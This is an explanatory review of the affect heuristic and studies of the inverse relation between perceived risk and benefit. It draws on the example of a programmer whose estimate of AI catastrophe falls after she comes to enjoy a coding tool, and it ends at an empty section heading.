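# The affect heuristic and inverse judgments of AI benefit and risk

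## What the affect heuristic is and what a catastrophe estimate measures

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person judges how risky and how beneficial something is from an overall feeling about it, instead of from separate evidence on each. Psychologists proposed it around 2000 to explain a regular finding in studies of how people see hazards, that the more benefit people see in a technology, the less risk they tend to see in it. This negative correlation between judged risk and judged benefit is called the inverse relation. The early studies covered technologies such as nuclear power, pesticides and food preservatives. Artificial intelligence raises the same issue in a new form, because some people who use AI every day also state how likely they think it is to end in disaster.

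In January, a hypothetical programmer puts the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster at 20%. Such a number is a catastrophe estimate, which people in the field often call p(doom). She then works with an AI coding tool for three months and enjoys it a great deal. It takes over chores she disliked, and she finishes a project she had put off for a year. When a friend asks for her estimate in April, she says 5%.

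Her estimate could have fallen for several reasons. She may have learned something relevant to the chance of disaster, such as how reliably the tool follows its instructions, and a calculation can show how much that evidence should change her estimate. She may now count fewer outcomes as a disaster. She may have started answering a different question without noticing, so that 20% was a probability but 5% means something closer to "this is worth it". Or she may have learned nothing relevant but come to like AI, and lowered her estimate because of that. Only the last case is the affect heuristic, and the friend, who hears only the two numbers, cannot tell which case it is.

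### Affect, heuristics and two sources of feeling

Affect here means a feeling, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. It is usually much milder than an emotion such as fear. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) illustrates it with the words "treasure" and "hate", which most readers react to before thinking. The term covers both a person's state and the good or bad quality a thing has for that person, and the two usually go together.

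A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman popularized the idea in the 1970s with examples such as the availability heuristic, where people judge how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that affect can serve as a similar cue. On their account, people's mental images of objects and events carry positive and negative tags. These tags form an "affective pool" that people consult when making a judgment. This takes less effort than weighing pros and cons or recalling many relevant cases, so people should rely on it most when the judgment is complex or when they have little time or attention.

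A catastrophe estimate is complex because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and the answer depends on a long chain of uncertain steps. That gives some reason to expect affect to play a part. But many people who state such estimates have thought about them for years, and deliberation should weaken the heuristic. Finucane and colleagues treated it as an open empirical question in which situations the heuristic has the most influence.

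Relying on feeling is also not a mistake in itself. Slovic and colleagues draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to a frontal region of the brain. These patients kept their intelligence and memory but could no longer attach feelings to the expected results of their actions. In a card game, they kept choosing decks with large payoffs and occasional ruinous losses, which other players learned to avoid. Feelings can reflect what a person has learned. If a feeling moved the programmer's estimate, we still need to ask what produced that feeling.

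Psychologists distinguish integral feeling, which comes from the thing being judged, from incidental feeling, which has some other cause, such as the day's mood. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a woman eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows her a photograph of a starving child. Her feeling about the child is integral to her decision whether to donate, while her good mood from the sunshine is incidental, though she may mistake it for a reaction to the request. In experiments, this error tended to shrink or vanish when researchers drew people's attention to the real cause of their mood.

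The programmer's case falls between the two. Her pleasure is integral to the coding tool, but her catastrophe estimate concerns AI in general, and perhaps mainly systems that nobody has built yet. If she has a single mental image of "AI" that covers both, her pleasure in the tool will affect her view of the future systems. Little prompts her to discount that pleasure, either. Reminding people about the weather can lead them to discount a good mood caused by sunshine, but reminding her that her good feeling comes from AI would seem to confirm that it belongs in the judgment.

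### One feeling, two judgments

In the model of Finucane and colleagues, a person's overall feeling about a thing comes first and influences their judgments of both its benefit and its risk. A person who likes the thing will therefore judge its benefit high and its risk low, and a person who dislikes it will do the opposite. This inverse relation appears without anyone reasoning from one judgment to the other.

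Information about either side can change the overall feeling, and the changed feeling then alters the judgment of the other side. Four predictions follow.

| What a person learns | Effect on the overall feeling | Predicted effect on the other judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is high | More favourable | Perceived risk falls |
| The benefit is low | Less favourable | Perceived risk rises |
| The risk is high | Less favourable | Perceived benefit falls |
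| The risk is low | More favourable | Perceived benefit rises |

In the first row, a reader learns that nuclear power can supply a great deal of electricity without imported oil. The text does not mention accidents or waste. The reader now likes nuclear power somewhat more and, judging its risk from that feeling, rates the risk lower than before. A reader who judged risk and benefit separately would have no reason to change the risk rating. This difference makes the model testable, and in experiments with short texts of this kind, ratings tended to move as the model predicts. The attribute participants read about (here benefit) is called the manipulated attribute, and the other (here risk) is the non-manipulated attribute.

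Two other processes can make a person more optimistic about AI. One is desirability bias, which *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) defines as overoptimism about an outcome that results from wanting it. This bias starts from a wish about how things will turn out, whereas the affect heuristic starts from a liking for the thing itself. The other process is feeling safer because one has control. It also differs from the affect heuristic, since a programmer who checks every change a tool makes may feel safe with a tool she dislikes.

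### Why the inverse relation is puzzling

Risk and benefit are different properties. Finucane and colleagues give the example of roller blades, whose benefit is an entertaining pastime and whose risk is injury in a collision with a car. You can learn almost nothing about the traffic from how much fun the skater has. Yet in survey after survey, people rated vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays low in risk and high in benefit, and smoking, alcoholic drinks and food additives high in risk and low in benefit. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, a later study of how people's thinking styles affect the pattern, cites similar findings for environmental hazards, new technologies and financial judgments.

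Across real activities, risk and benefit may even be positively correlated. Highly beneficial activities can be safe or dangerous, and people tolerate the dangerous ones for their benefits. Activities that are both dangerous and useless rarely last, because governments ban them or people give them up.

Suppose that every activity has either high or low risk and either high or low benefit, and that all four combinations are equally common. The correlation between risk and benefit is then zero. If this filter removes every activity with high risk and low benefit, the correlation among the remaining activities is +0.5. One in three of them has high risk, compared with one in two of those with high benefit. Someone who understood this filter, and learned only that a technology was highly beneficial, should therefore think it somewhat more likely to be dangerous. The affect heuristic pushes that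 person toward judging it less dangerous.

The filter argument has limits. Finucane and colleagues hypothesized the positive correlation but did not measure it, and Slovic and colleagues later wrote that risk and benefit correlate "positively (if at all)" in the world. Cigarettes got through the filter despite having high risk and little benefit. The correlation in a survey also depends on which items the researchers list. A person who rates vaccines as useful and fairly safe, and cigarettes as neither, has made no error. A negative correlation across a list of hazards is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The four predictions offer a stronger test because they concern how a person's judgment of risk changes when they receive information only about benefit, and vice versa.

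### Three quantities called "risk"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of the word "risk", including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Three quantities matter for the programmer's two answers: a risk rating, the probability of a stated event, and the acceptability of a gamble.

A risk rating is an answer on a scale from "not at all risky" to "very risky". Finucane and colleagues asked participants to rate, on seven- or ten-point scales, the risk that a technology posed to society as a whole. A rating of 7 out of 10 for nuclear power does not specify a probability, which harm the person had in mind, how bad it would be or by when it would happen. According to the encyclopedia entry, such ratings depend partly on things like control and "tampering with nature", and express attitudes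 and expectations more than perception. Some respondents may also subtract the benefits before they answer, so that "not very risky" means "not very risky, considering what we get for it". Finucane and colleagues conceded that the earlier rating studies could not rule this out.

A catastrophe estimate is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a stated event will happen, provided that the person has fixed the event, the deadline and any conditions, such as whether anyone builds AI of a certain capability. The estimate depends heavily on the event chosen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 70%. Someone could accept either figure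 and still put extinction at 1%. Wording can matter even among questions about extinction or similar outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports a median of 5% on three of the four versions of the question and 10% on the other. If the programmer's friend phrased the question differently in April, some of the drop may come from that.

Whether a gamble is acceptable depends on both what could go wrong and what could go right. In expected utility theory, the standard approach in decision theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that AI leads either to a catastrophe, with probability *p* and a loss of size *L*, or to a good outcome with a benefit of size *B*, and that going without AI has a value of zero. Going ahead with AI then has the value (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive when *p* is smaller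 than *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose the loss is 9 units and the benefit is 1. The gamble is acceptable only if the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is below 10%, so someone who estimates it at 20% should reject the gamble. If three months with a coding tool persuade her that the benefit is 3 units, the limit rises to 25%, and she should accept the gamble even though her estimate of *p* is still 20%. Good news about benefits can reasonably change her decision because benefits enter the calculation directly. It should lower her estimate of *p* only if it is also evidence about catastrophe.

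Many people would demand a lower limit than this formula gives. According to the encyclopedia entry, expected utility leaves no room for the extra caution about very large disasters that many find reasonable. The entry also distinguishes pessimism, which concerns the probabilities a person believes, from cautiousness, which concerns how the person chooses. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% can still disagree about whether to build the technology.

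A feeling can change one of the three quantities without changing another. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, observe that many people strongly fear a plane crash while recognising that it is very unlikely. Similarly, the programmer could come to feel much easier about AI and rate its risk far lower without changing the probability she would defend in an argument. But Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, hold that affect can also serve as a cue for probability judgments. In an experiment they describe, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean, and many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance.

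Those people could see the correct odds and distinguish them from how likely the outcome felt, but no one can supply the correct odds of an AI catastrophe. When the programmer says 5%, she may be reporting a conclusion she reached by reasoning or turning a feeling into a percentage, and she may not know which.

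## Rating studies: people see beneficial things as less risky

Most evidence for the inverse relation comes from studies in which people rate the risk and benefit of each hazard on a list. Researchers then calculate the correlation, *r*, between the two ratings. It ranges from −1 (one rating falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (both rise together in a straight line). For whole lists of hazards, reported values range from about zero to −0.86. Studies differ in the hazards they list, the wording of their questions and the type of correlation they use, and each of these can change the result.

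### The 1978 study and its replications

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. The researchers told one group to judge each item's benefit to society and ignore its risks, and the other to judge the risk of dying from it and ignore its benefits. Participants ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as beneficial or risky as the lowest item.

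Finucane and colleagues cite this study among those that found an inverse relation, but Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relation between judged risk and judged benefit. They did find a relation between benefit and *acceptable* risk. Participants said how many times safer each item would have to become to be acceptable, or how many times riskier it could become and still be acceptable. The acceptable risk levels calculated from these answers correlated with benefit at 0.42 in the risk group and 0.31 in the benefit group. So participants tolerated somewhat more risk from beneficial things without seeing them as less dangerous.

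In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans, keeping the 30 items and most of the wording. People still ranked the hazards in much the same order. Risk and benefit were again unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.07, and this time benefit had no significant relation to acceptable risk either. No inverse relation appeared because only some hazards fit that pattern. Vaccinations (average benefit 70, risk 20) and handguns (26 and 77) did, but firefighting (59 and 56) and police work (61 and 54) scored high on both, and food colouring scored 17 on both.

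A team at the University of Hong Kong later planned another replication as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the methods before data collection. In Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to decision letter #176*, the team argued that the two earlier studies had too few items to detect anything but a very large correlation. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the difference from later results. With 30 items, a measured correlation of 0.07 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.4, which is consistent with a weak inverse relation but not a strong one.

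*Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link* (Frank, 2022), a master's thesis with the same title as the registered plan, reports results for the plan's 18 items, of which 14 came from the original 30 and four were new items about the Covid-19 pandemic. Across these items, risk and benefit correlated at −0.63 when separate groups rated them and −0.69 when the same people rated both. The confidence interval for the first figure is wide (−0.85 to −0.22), and Frank labels both analyses exploratory. The change of items may explain part of the difference from the earlier studies, because a few items like firefighting can considerably weaken a negative correlation.

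Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) also found the inverse relation in a more recent replication, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*. They had 382 people rate both the risk and the benefit of 24 activities and technologies, including nine tied to current concerns such as global warming and fake news. They describe the inverse relation in the individual data as very strong.

### Three correlations from the same ratings

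Researchers can calculate three correlations between risk and benefit from one set of ratings. A *correlation of averages* compares hazards using the mean risk and benefit ratings for each. A *within-person correlation* also compares hazards, but uses a single person's ratings. An *across-person correlation* shows whether people who rate one hazard's benefit higher also rate its risk lower.

The invented ratings below show how far the three can differ. Each cell gives a benefit rating followed by a risk rating, both from 1 to 7.

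| | Vaccination | Nuclear power | Cigarettes | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 | −1 |
| Ben | 4, 2 | 6, 6 | 4, 6 | +0.5 |
| Cleo | 6, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | +0.5 |
| **Average** | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 | |
| **Across-person correlation** | +1 | +1 | +1 | |

The correlation of averages is −1, because the group's average risk rating rises by one point each time its average benefit rating falls by one. Only Ana's ratings follow that pattern, and the mean of the three within-person correlations is zero. For each hazard, the people who see more benefit also see more risk. For example, Ben thinks nuclear power has large effects, both good and bad, while Cleo thinks it has little effect of either kind.

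Real ratings diverge less, but the choice of correlation still matters. Finucane and colleagues calculated all three for 26 Australian psychology students who rated 23 hazards with no time limit. The correlation of averages was −0.75, or −0.62 without cigarettes and solar power, two extreme items that had a large influence on the result. Without those two items, the mean within-person correlation was −0.33. The across-person correlations, calculated for all 23 hazards, averaged only −0.12. (All three were more strongly negative among students who had to answer quickly.)

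Correlations between average ratings are the largest partly because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual raters. A strong correlation between averages is therefore weak evidence of how closely any one person's judgments of risk and benefit are linked.

The across-person correlation measures how perceived risk varies with perceived benefit among people rating the same technology. It comes closest to the case of someone whose view of one technology changes, such as the programmer who came to like AI. Among Finucane's students who rated without a time limit, it was −0.44 for mobile phones, −0.07 for nuclear power plants and +0.07 for alcoholic drinks. With only 26 raters, these figures are very uncertain.

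Frank's figures come from 349 people and are much stronger: −0.62 for Covid-19 vaccines, −0.53 for vaccinations in general, −0.48 for lockdowns and −0.46 for handguns. These subjects are all publicly controversial, and people who have taken a side may be more likely to judge risk and benefit together. However, *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues* (1984), in which 159 people judged 15 health-related items, reports that the direction of the relation depended on the item.

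Even the across-person correlation compares different people at one time, so it may not match what happens when one person changes their mind. Suppose Cleo, who rated nuclear power 2 for both benefit and risk, reads about it and a year later rates its benefit 5 and its risk 1. Her risk rating has fallen as her benefit rating has risen, although the across-person correlation in the table was +1. A strong negative correlation across people also would not guarantee that Cleo's two ratings move in opposite directions. Researchers would have to ask the same person about the same technology at least twice to see whether they do.

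### Ways of asking and cognitive ability

People who rate risk and benefit in one sitting might deliberately contrast their answers. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tested whether this creates the inverse relation. They analysed ratings of 64 activities, on scales from 1 to 7, by 575 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35. One group rated only risk, another only benefit, and a third both. The correlation between the activities' average risk and benefit ratings was −0.86 when the ratings came from separate groups and −0.85 when the same people rated both, so the relation does not depend on answering the two questions together. In the group that rated both, the mean within-person correlation was −0.50.

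The correlation between perceived risk and benefit was strongest for health (−0.92), followed by social and economic activities (−0.82), thrill-seeking (−0.76) and recreation (−0.35). Skagerlund and colleagues point out that many of the recreational activities, such as watching television and playing chess, have little obvious risk or benefit.

The list also included activities that most people would agree are harmful or harmless. In a second study with nearly the same questionnaire, taking ecstasy averaged 6.28 for risk and 1.65 for benefit, while reading averaged 1.42 and 6.10. Cocaine, smoking and shoplifting had ratings similar to ecstasy, and resting and drinking water had ratings similar to reading. As with vaccines and cigarettes, someone who judged the risk and benefit of each activity carefully and separately would still produce a clear negative correlation.

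This complicates the second study, in which Skagerlund and colleagues treated the correlation between each person's risk and benefit ratings as a measure of how much that person relied on the affect heuristic. They gave 41 university students the questionnaire and a series of cognitive tests. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to −0.86, with a mean of −0.54. The inverse relation tended to be weaker among students who scored higher on general intelligence, arithmetic, understanding of statistics and cognitive reflection.

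Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an answer that comes to mind quickly. In one test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. After the researchers controlled for general intelligence, cognitive reflection still predicted a weaker inverse relation (*r* = 0.32), but arithmetic skill and understanding of statistics did not. Working memory and the ability to suppress distractions were unrelated to the strength of the inverse relation even before this control.

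If the inverse relation comes from a quick feeling, people who check their first reactions should show less of it. These results fit that prediction but support it only weakly. The study had 41 participants and tested eight abilities, and the *p*-value for cognitive reflection was 0.043, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Skagerlund and colleagues call the work exploratory and advise caution.

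Cognitive reflection is also different from expertise, which is knowledge of a particular subject. Skagerlund and colleagues cite a study in which professional financial traders scored higher on cognitive reflection than other bank employees and people outside finance, and also took more risks. That finding is about willingness to take risks, so we can't infer from it whether experts on a technology judge its risk and benefit more independently than other people do.

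### Cause and error

According to Finucane and colleagues, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic (1994) found that the inverse relation between a person's risk and benefit judgments was linked to that person's general evaluation of the hazard. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risk low and its benefit high, and people who disliked it tended to do the opposite.

The affect heuristic would produce this pattern, but so would other processes. Someone might first conclude that vaccines are safe and effective, and like them for that reason. Or a third factor might influence both the feeling and the judgments. For example, a person who trusts doctors may believe what they say about a vaccine's benefits and side effects, and also feel good about vaccination. Ratings collected at one time cannot show whether the feeling or the judgments came first.

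Skagerlund and colleagues mention a study that collected risk and benefit judgments twice, two years apart, and found them moderately stable. That stability doesn't show whether people who came to see more benefit also came to see less risk. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how each person's two ratings changed.

An inverse relation could also arise because participants subtract benefits from risks before they answer. To prevent this, the 1978 study asked for "gross" risks and benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber kept those instructions, and neither study found an inverse relation. This suggests that subtraction may contribute to the relation found elsewhere, but the two studies also used unusual scales and included several items that were both dangerous and useful, which could also explain the result.

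A negative correlation across people also does not show that anyone made a mistake. One person may have read trial results showing that a Covid-19 vaccine prevents many deaths and rarely causes serious harm. Another may have read false reports that it is useless and dangerous. Even if both used what they had read to judge risk and benefit separately, their ratings would contribute to a negative correlation. The second person would be wrong about the vaccine because of bad information, not because a feeling had replaced the evidence.

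Researchers would need correct ratings to identify an error in the ratings themselves, and it is hard to say what those would be. In one of the reviews of the Hong Kong plan published in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (Chambers, 2022), Fox-Glassman warned that people may judge risk by lives lost and benefit by economic gains, so the same number may mean different things on the two scales.

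## Experiments: telling people about benefits lowers the risk they see

Researchers can test whether people's judgment of a technology's benefits influences their judgment of its risk by telling them about the benefits, but not the risks, and checking whether their risk ratings change. Finucane and colleagues did this in the second of the two experiments they published in 2000. In the first, they had people rate risks and benefits under time pressure.

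### Rating against the clock

If people produce the inverse relation by subtracting benefits from risks before they answer, hurrying them should weaken it, because subtraction takes thought. If people instead consult an overall feeling, which takes almost no time, hurrying them should strengthen the relation.

Finucane and colleagues tested this with 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia, who rated 23 items such as cars, pesticides and air travel on seven-point scales. They randomly assigned 28 students to work under time pressure. A clock on the screen ran from green to red in 5.2 seconds, then a sign flashed and the computer beeped until the student answered. The other 26, who are the students described in the previous section, had no time limit.

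The inverse relation was stronger under time pressure. The across-person correlation, which compares different people's ratings of the same item, averaged −0.37 with a time limit and −0.12 without one. For alcoholic drinks it was −0.71 with the limit and +0.07 without, and for chemical plants −0.62 and −0.10. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, but the difference was statistically significant for only five of them. Within-person correlations were also more negative on average (−0.45 compared with −0.33), but that difference only approached significance.

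The students with the clock did not hurry much. They took an average of 101 seconds over their risk ratings, or about 4.4 seconds per item, while the others took 127 seconds, or about 5.5 per item. The clock may therefore have worked partly by making students tense. That would fit the reasoning of Finucane and colleagues, who expected time pressure to raise arousal, which makes feelings more prominent, and to use up attention needed for careful thought.

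The result is evidence against deliberate subtraction, but weaker evidence that people rely on feeling, because people in a hurry may use any opinion they already hold, including one they reached by reasoning. A student who decided years ago that pesticides do more harm than good can recall that conclusion in four seconds. The experiment also compared different people, so it could not show how a person's view of a risk changes when they learn about a benefit.

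### Texts about one side of a technology

In the second experiment, undergraduates at the University of Oregon rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives to US society as a whole, on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. Each student read only one kind of text: high benefit, low benefit, high risk or low risk. The paper reports 213 students in one place and 219 in another, and the four groups add up to 219.

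Students given the high-benefit text on nuclear power read that it does not depend on dwindling fossil fuels or on oil from distant countries. They also read that it already supplied a substantial share of US electricity, that the supply was almost unlimited, and that it could meet growing demand and help the economy. The text did not mention accidents, radiation or waste. The low-benefit text stated that nuclear power supplied only a small percentage of the country's electricity, and that solar power, wind, energy saving and generators on factory boilers could replace it.

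The two texts on risk were just as one-sided. One described radioactive hazards from mining to waste storage, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and plutonium that could end up in weapons. The other described a good safety record, federal regulators at every plant, and the finding that Three Mile Island had not harmed anyone's health.

A perfectly careful reader might lower the risk rating slightly after reading the high-benefit text, because nuclear plants that already supply much of the country's electricity have been running on a large scale, and because dependence on foreign oil is itself a danger to society. It is hard to see why such a reader would lower the rating by much.

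In the group that read the low-risk texts, the mean rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. The mean rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although these students had read only about safety. The benefit rating rose by almost as much as the risk rating fell.

Four kinds of text on three technologies gave 12 such comparisons. For each, Finucane and colleagues divided the mean change in a rating by its standard error, which indicates how much the mean would vary by chance. They did this for the attribute the students had read about and for the other attribute. The two sets of results correlated at −0.75, so when one rating went up, the other tended to go down. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives, which did not raise perceived risk.

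The correlation of −0.75 measures how consistently the two ratings moved in opposite directions, but not how far they moved. It could have been close to −1 even if every text had changed the rating of the manipulated attribute by a full point and the other rating by only a hundredth of a point in the opposite direction. It is also based on group averages, which hide how much individual students differed.

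The paper's less quoted figures show how individual students responded. Each of the 219 students read three texts, which makes 657 trials.

| Rating of the manipulated attribute | Share of all trials | Other rating moved as predicted | Other rating moved the opposite way | Other rating did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved as the text intended | 50% | 45% | 23% | 31% |
| Did not change | 33% | 20% | 15% | 64% |
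| Moved the wrong way | 16% | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| **All trials** | 100% | 34% | 22% | 44% |

The texts changed the rating they targeted as intended in only half of the trials. In 45% of those trials, the other rating also moved as predicted, so both changes occurred in fewer than a quarter of all trials.

The 45% also comes from a selected group. Suppose a student felt more positive about natural gas the second time for a reason unrelated to the text, such as a better mood. If this student had read the high-benefit text, the trial would probably count as a success on both ratings. The bottom row avoids this selection because it includes every trial. There, the rating of the non-manipulated attribute moved as predicted in 34% of trials and the opposite way in 22%. The texts therefore made predicted changes more common than opposite ones, but in most trials this rating stayed the same or moved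 against the prediction.

### A replication with 1,552 people

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the original texts. They recruited 806 people in the United States and 1,008 in the United Kingdom, and registered their methods and analysis in advance. They excluded 70 people under rules set beforehand, for example because they guessed the hypothesis. They also left out 192 British participants who read about both risks and benefits, since those answers could not show the effect of one on the other. That left 1,552 people and 4,656 trials.

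Efendic and colleagues calculated the correlation in the original way and got −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. They then analysed the results with mixed models, a form of regression that takes into account that one person's answers about three technologies will probably be similar. This method also uses how far each rating moved, which a count of successful trials leaves out.

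| Text | Rating of the other attribute | Prediction | Mean change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | Falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rises | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | Falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rises | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held. People who read only about benefits lowered their risk ratings by 0.62 points on average, about 7% of the scale's range. With so many participants, this drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Efendic and colleagues stress that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feeling links the benefit and risk ratings.

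The low-benefit texts did not raise perceived risk. Average risk ratings fell slightly, by 0.14 points. With a standard error of 0.05, that fall is probably not just chance, but Efendic and colleagues treat it as no effect. The texts did convince people that the benefits were low, since their benefit ratings fell considerably. Two of the three low-benefit texts had also failed to raise perceived risk in 2000, so this result is unlikely to be a quirk of the new samples.

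### Why the asymmetry matters

Information about benefits affected perceived risk much less than information about risks affected perceived benefit. Based on the mixed-model coefficients, benefit ratings differed by about 2.3 points between the high-benefit and low-benefit texts, while risk ratings differed by only about 0.5 points. Between the high-risk and low-risk texts, risk ratings differed by about 2.8 points and benefit ratings by about 1.8 points. So the benefit texts affected risk ratings about a fifth as much as they affected benefit ratings, whereas the risk texts affected benefit ratings about two-thirds as much as they affected risk ratings.

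The programmer who came to like her coding tool learned about a benefit, so if the same pattern applies to her, she would show the weaker of the two effects. Someone who reads a reassuring report on AI safety and then expects more benefit from AI would show the stronger one.

The asymmetry is also a problem for the simplest version of the affect heuristic, in which bad news about benefits should raise perceived risk. Efendic and colleagues suggest several reasons why this did not happen. People may not feel much when they read about low benefits, for example that natural gas cannot power a refrigerator. They may also pay more attention to risks than to benefits in general.

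They also suggest that people know something about how risk and benefit go together in the world. In the earlier example, where nothing both dangerous and useless survives, one in three activities has high risk. Learning that an activity has low benefit cuts the chance of high risk to zero, while learning that it has high benefit raises the chance only to one in two. Someone who reasoned this way would have a stronger reason to lower their risk rating after bad news about benefits than to raise it after good news.

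If people respond both to their feelings and to this regularity, the two effects could cancel out after a low-benefit text, while feelings could have the stronger effect after a high-benefit text. That would fit the results well, but Efendic and colleagues offered the explanation after seeing the data and did not test it.

The asymmetry could also come from asking people to rate the risk twice. Neither experiment included a group that read an irrelevant text, so we don't know how much ratings change just because people are asked again. If everyone's risk ratings had fallen by 0.38 points whatever they read, the two kinds of benefit text would have had equal and opposite effects of 0.24 points each. The effect of good news would then be less than half as large as it looks.

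We have no direct evidence of such a drift, and benefit ratings show little sign of one: they fell by 1.01 after the high-risk texts and rose by 0.74 after the low-risk texts. Still, the safest estimate of the effect of benefit information on perceived risk is the difference of about half a point between the high-benefit and low-benefit groups, because any drift that affects both groups equally cancels out.

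If the asymmetry is real and also holds for one person over time, its effects could accumulate. Suppose the programmer is delighted with her tool in February and disappointed with it in March. Her rating of AI's risk would fall in February and stay down in March, because bad news about benefits would not raise it. After several such cycles, she could see AI as much less risky than she did at first, but no more useful. This is speculation, because each participant read only one text about each technology. To test it, researchers would have to give the same people good and bad news in turn.

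### Products nobody had seen before

Most people already have opinions about nuclear power, which may limit how much a short text can change their views. *The Affect Heuristic in Early Judgments of Product Innovations* (King and Slovic, 2014) used the same design with new products: a wireless phone-charging mat, dissolving strips that vaccinate infants, and a simple GPS device that points back to a place the user has marked. The 150 participants rated each product on 11-point scales. After about half an hour of unrelated tasks, they read a text about either risks or benefits and rated the products again.

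The results were stronger than in the 2000 study. The correlation across the 12 comparisons was −0.87. The texts changed the manipulated attribute as intended in 59% of trials, and in 62% of those the other rating moved as predicted. Stronger results would be expected if people change their minds more easily about products that are new to them. But King and Slovic also asked participants to judge the products from their own point of view rather than society's, so novelty may not be the only reason.

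High-benefit texts were the least effective kind. King's (2011) dissertation, which also reports these studies, gives the results for each kind of text. The high-benefit texts raised benefit ratings in only 43% of trials and lowered them in 38%, whereas the high-risk texts raised risk ratings in 75%. Perhaps people discount praise for a new product because it sounds like advertising.

In two of the 12 comparisons, both involving benefit texts, the ratings did not move as predicted. After the high-benefit text on the charging mat, benefit ratings hardly changed but people saw more risk. After the low-benefit text on the vaccine strips, benefit ratings again hardly changed and people saw less risk. King and Slovic count these cases in favour of the affect heuristic because perceived benefit moved slightly in the opposite direction to perceived risk. That reading is generous, since neither change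 in perceived benefit was distinguishable from zero.

Some of the texts also contained information about both attributes, despite the researchers' efforts to separate them. The high-risk text on the GPS device includes reports that the battery ran out before users got back to the place they had marked, which makes the device less useful as well as riskier. According to the high-benefit text on the vaccine strips, children cannot spit them out and so receive the correct, full dose, which is also a safety advantage. A participant who changed both ratings after reading these texts may have been reasoning well. The nuclear power text of 2000 has less of this problem, so its results are better evidence that good news about benefits lowers the risk people perceive even when it gives them no reason to lower it.

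### Careful thought and other people's opinions

In another experiment, King and Slovic tested whether careful thought weakens the inverse relation. Participants rated a selection of 16 new products, including a one-wheeled motorcycle and a bowl that slows down a dog's eating. One group kept a nine-digit number in mind while rating each product. Another group listed and ranked each product's risks and benefits before rating it. A third group only gave ratings.

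The correlation between risk and benefit was −0.42 in the group without special instructions, −0.43 in the group that had to remember a number, and only −0.22 in the group that made lists. King and Slovic conclude that people ordinarily judge a new product much as they do when distracted. If so, writing down risks and benefits separately is a fairly easy way to weaken the link between them, though the lists did not eliminate it.

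This seems to conflict with the Australian experiment, in which time pressure did strengthen the relation. King suggests that remembering a number may be less disruptive than time pressure, or that the relation was already about as strong as it could get. The sample size is also unclear. Both versions of the study report that 150 people rated six products each, which should give 900 sets of ratings. The correlations in the dissertation cover 1,491, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

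In a small third experiment, King and Slovic tried to change how much people liked three products (a tricycle, a dog bowl and a fruit bowl) without telling them anything about risks or benefits. Before the 42 participants gave their ratings, the researchers told some that most people in an earlier study had liked the products, told others that most had disliked them, and told the rest nothing. Participants who heard that others disliked the products liked them less, averaging 6.74 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.06 in the group that heard nothing. That group's average benefit ratings were about 4 points higher than its risk ratings, but among those who heard the negative opinions, risk ratings were slightly higher.

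This comes closer to changing the feeling alone, but other people's opinions are also evidence. If most people dislike a tricycle, it may well be less safe or less useful than it looks. Telling people that others had *liked* the products had no detectable effect on liking or on the gap between the two ratings. So the experiment shows what happened when a message made people like a product less, but not whether liking it more would have made it seem safer.

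### How long the effect lasts and what the scale measures

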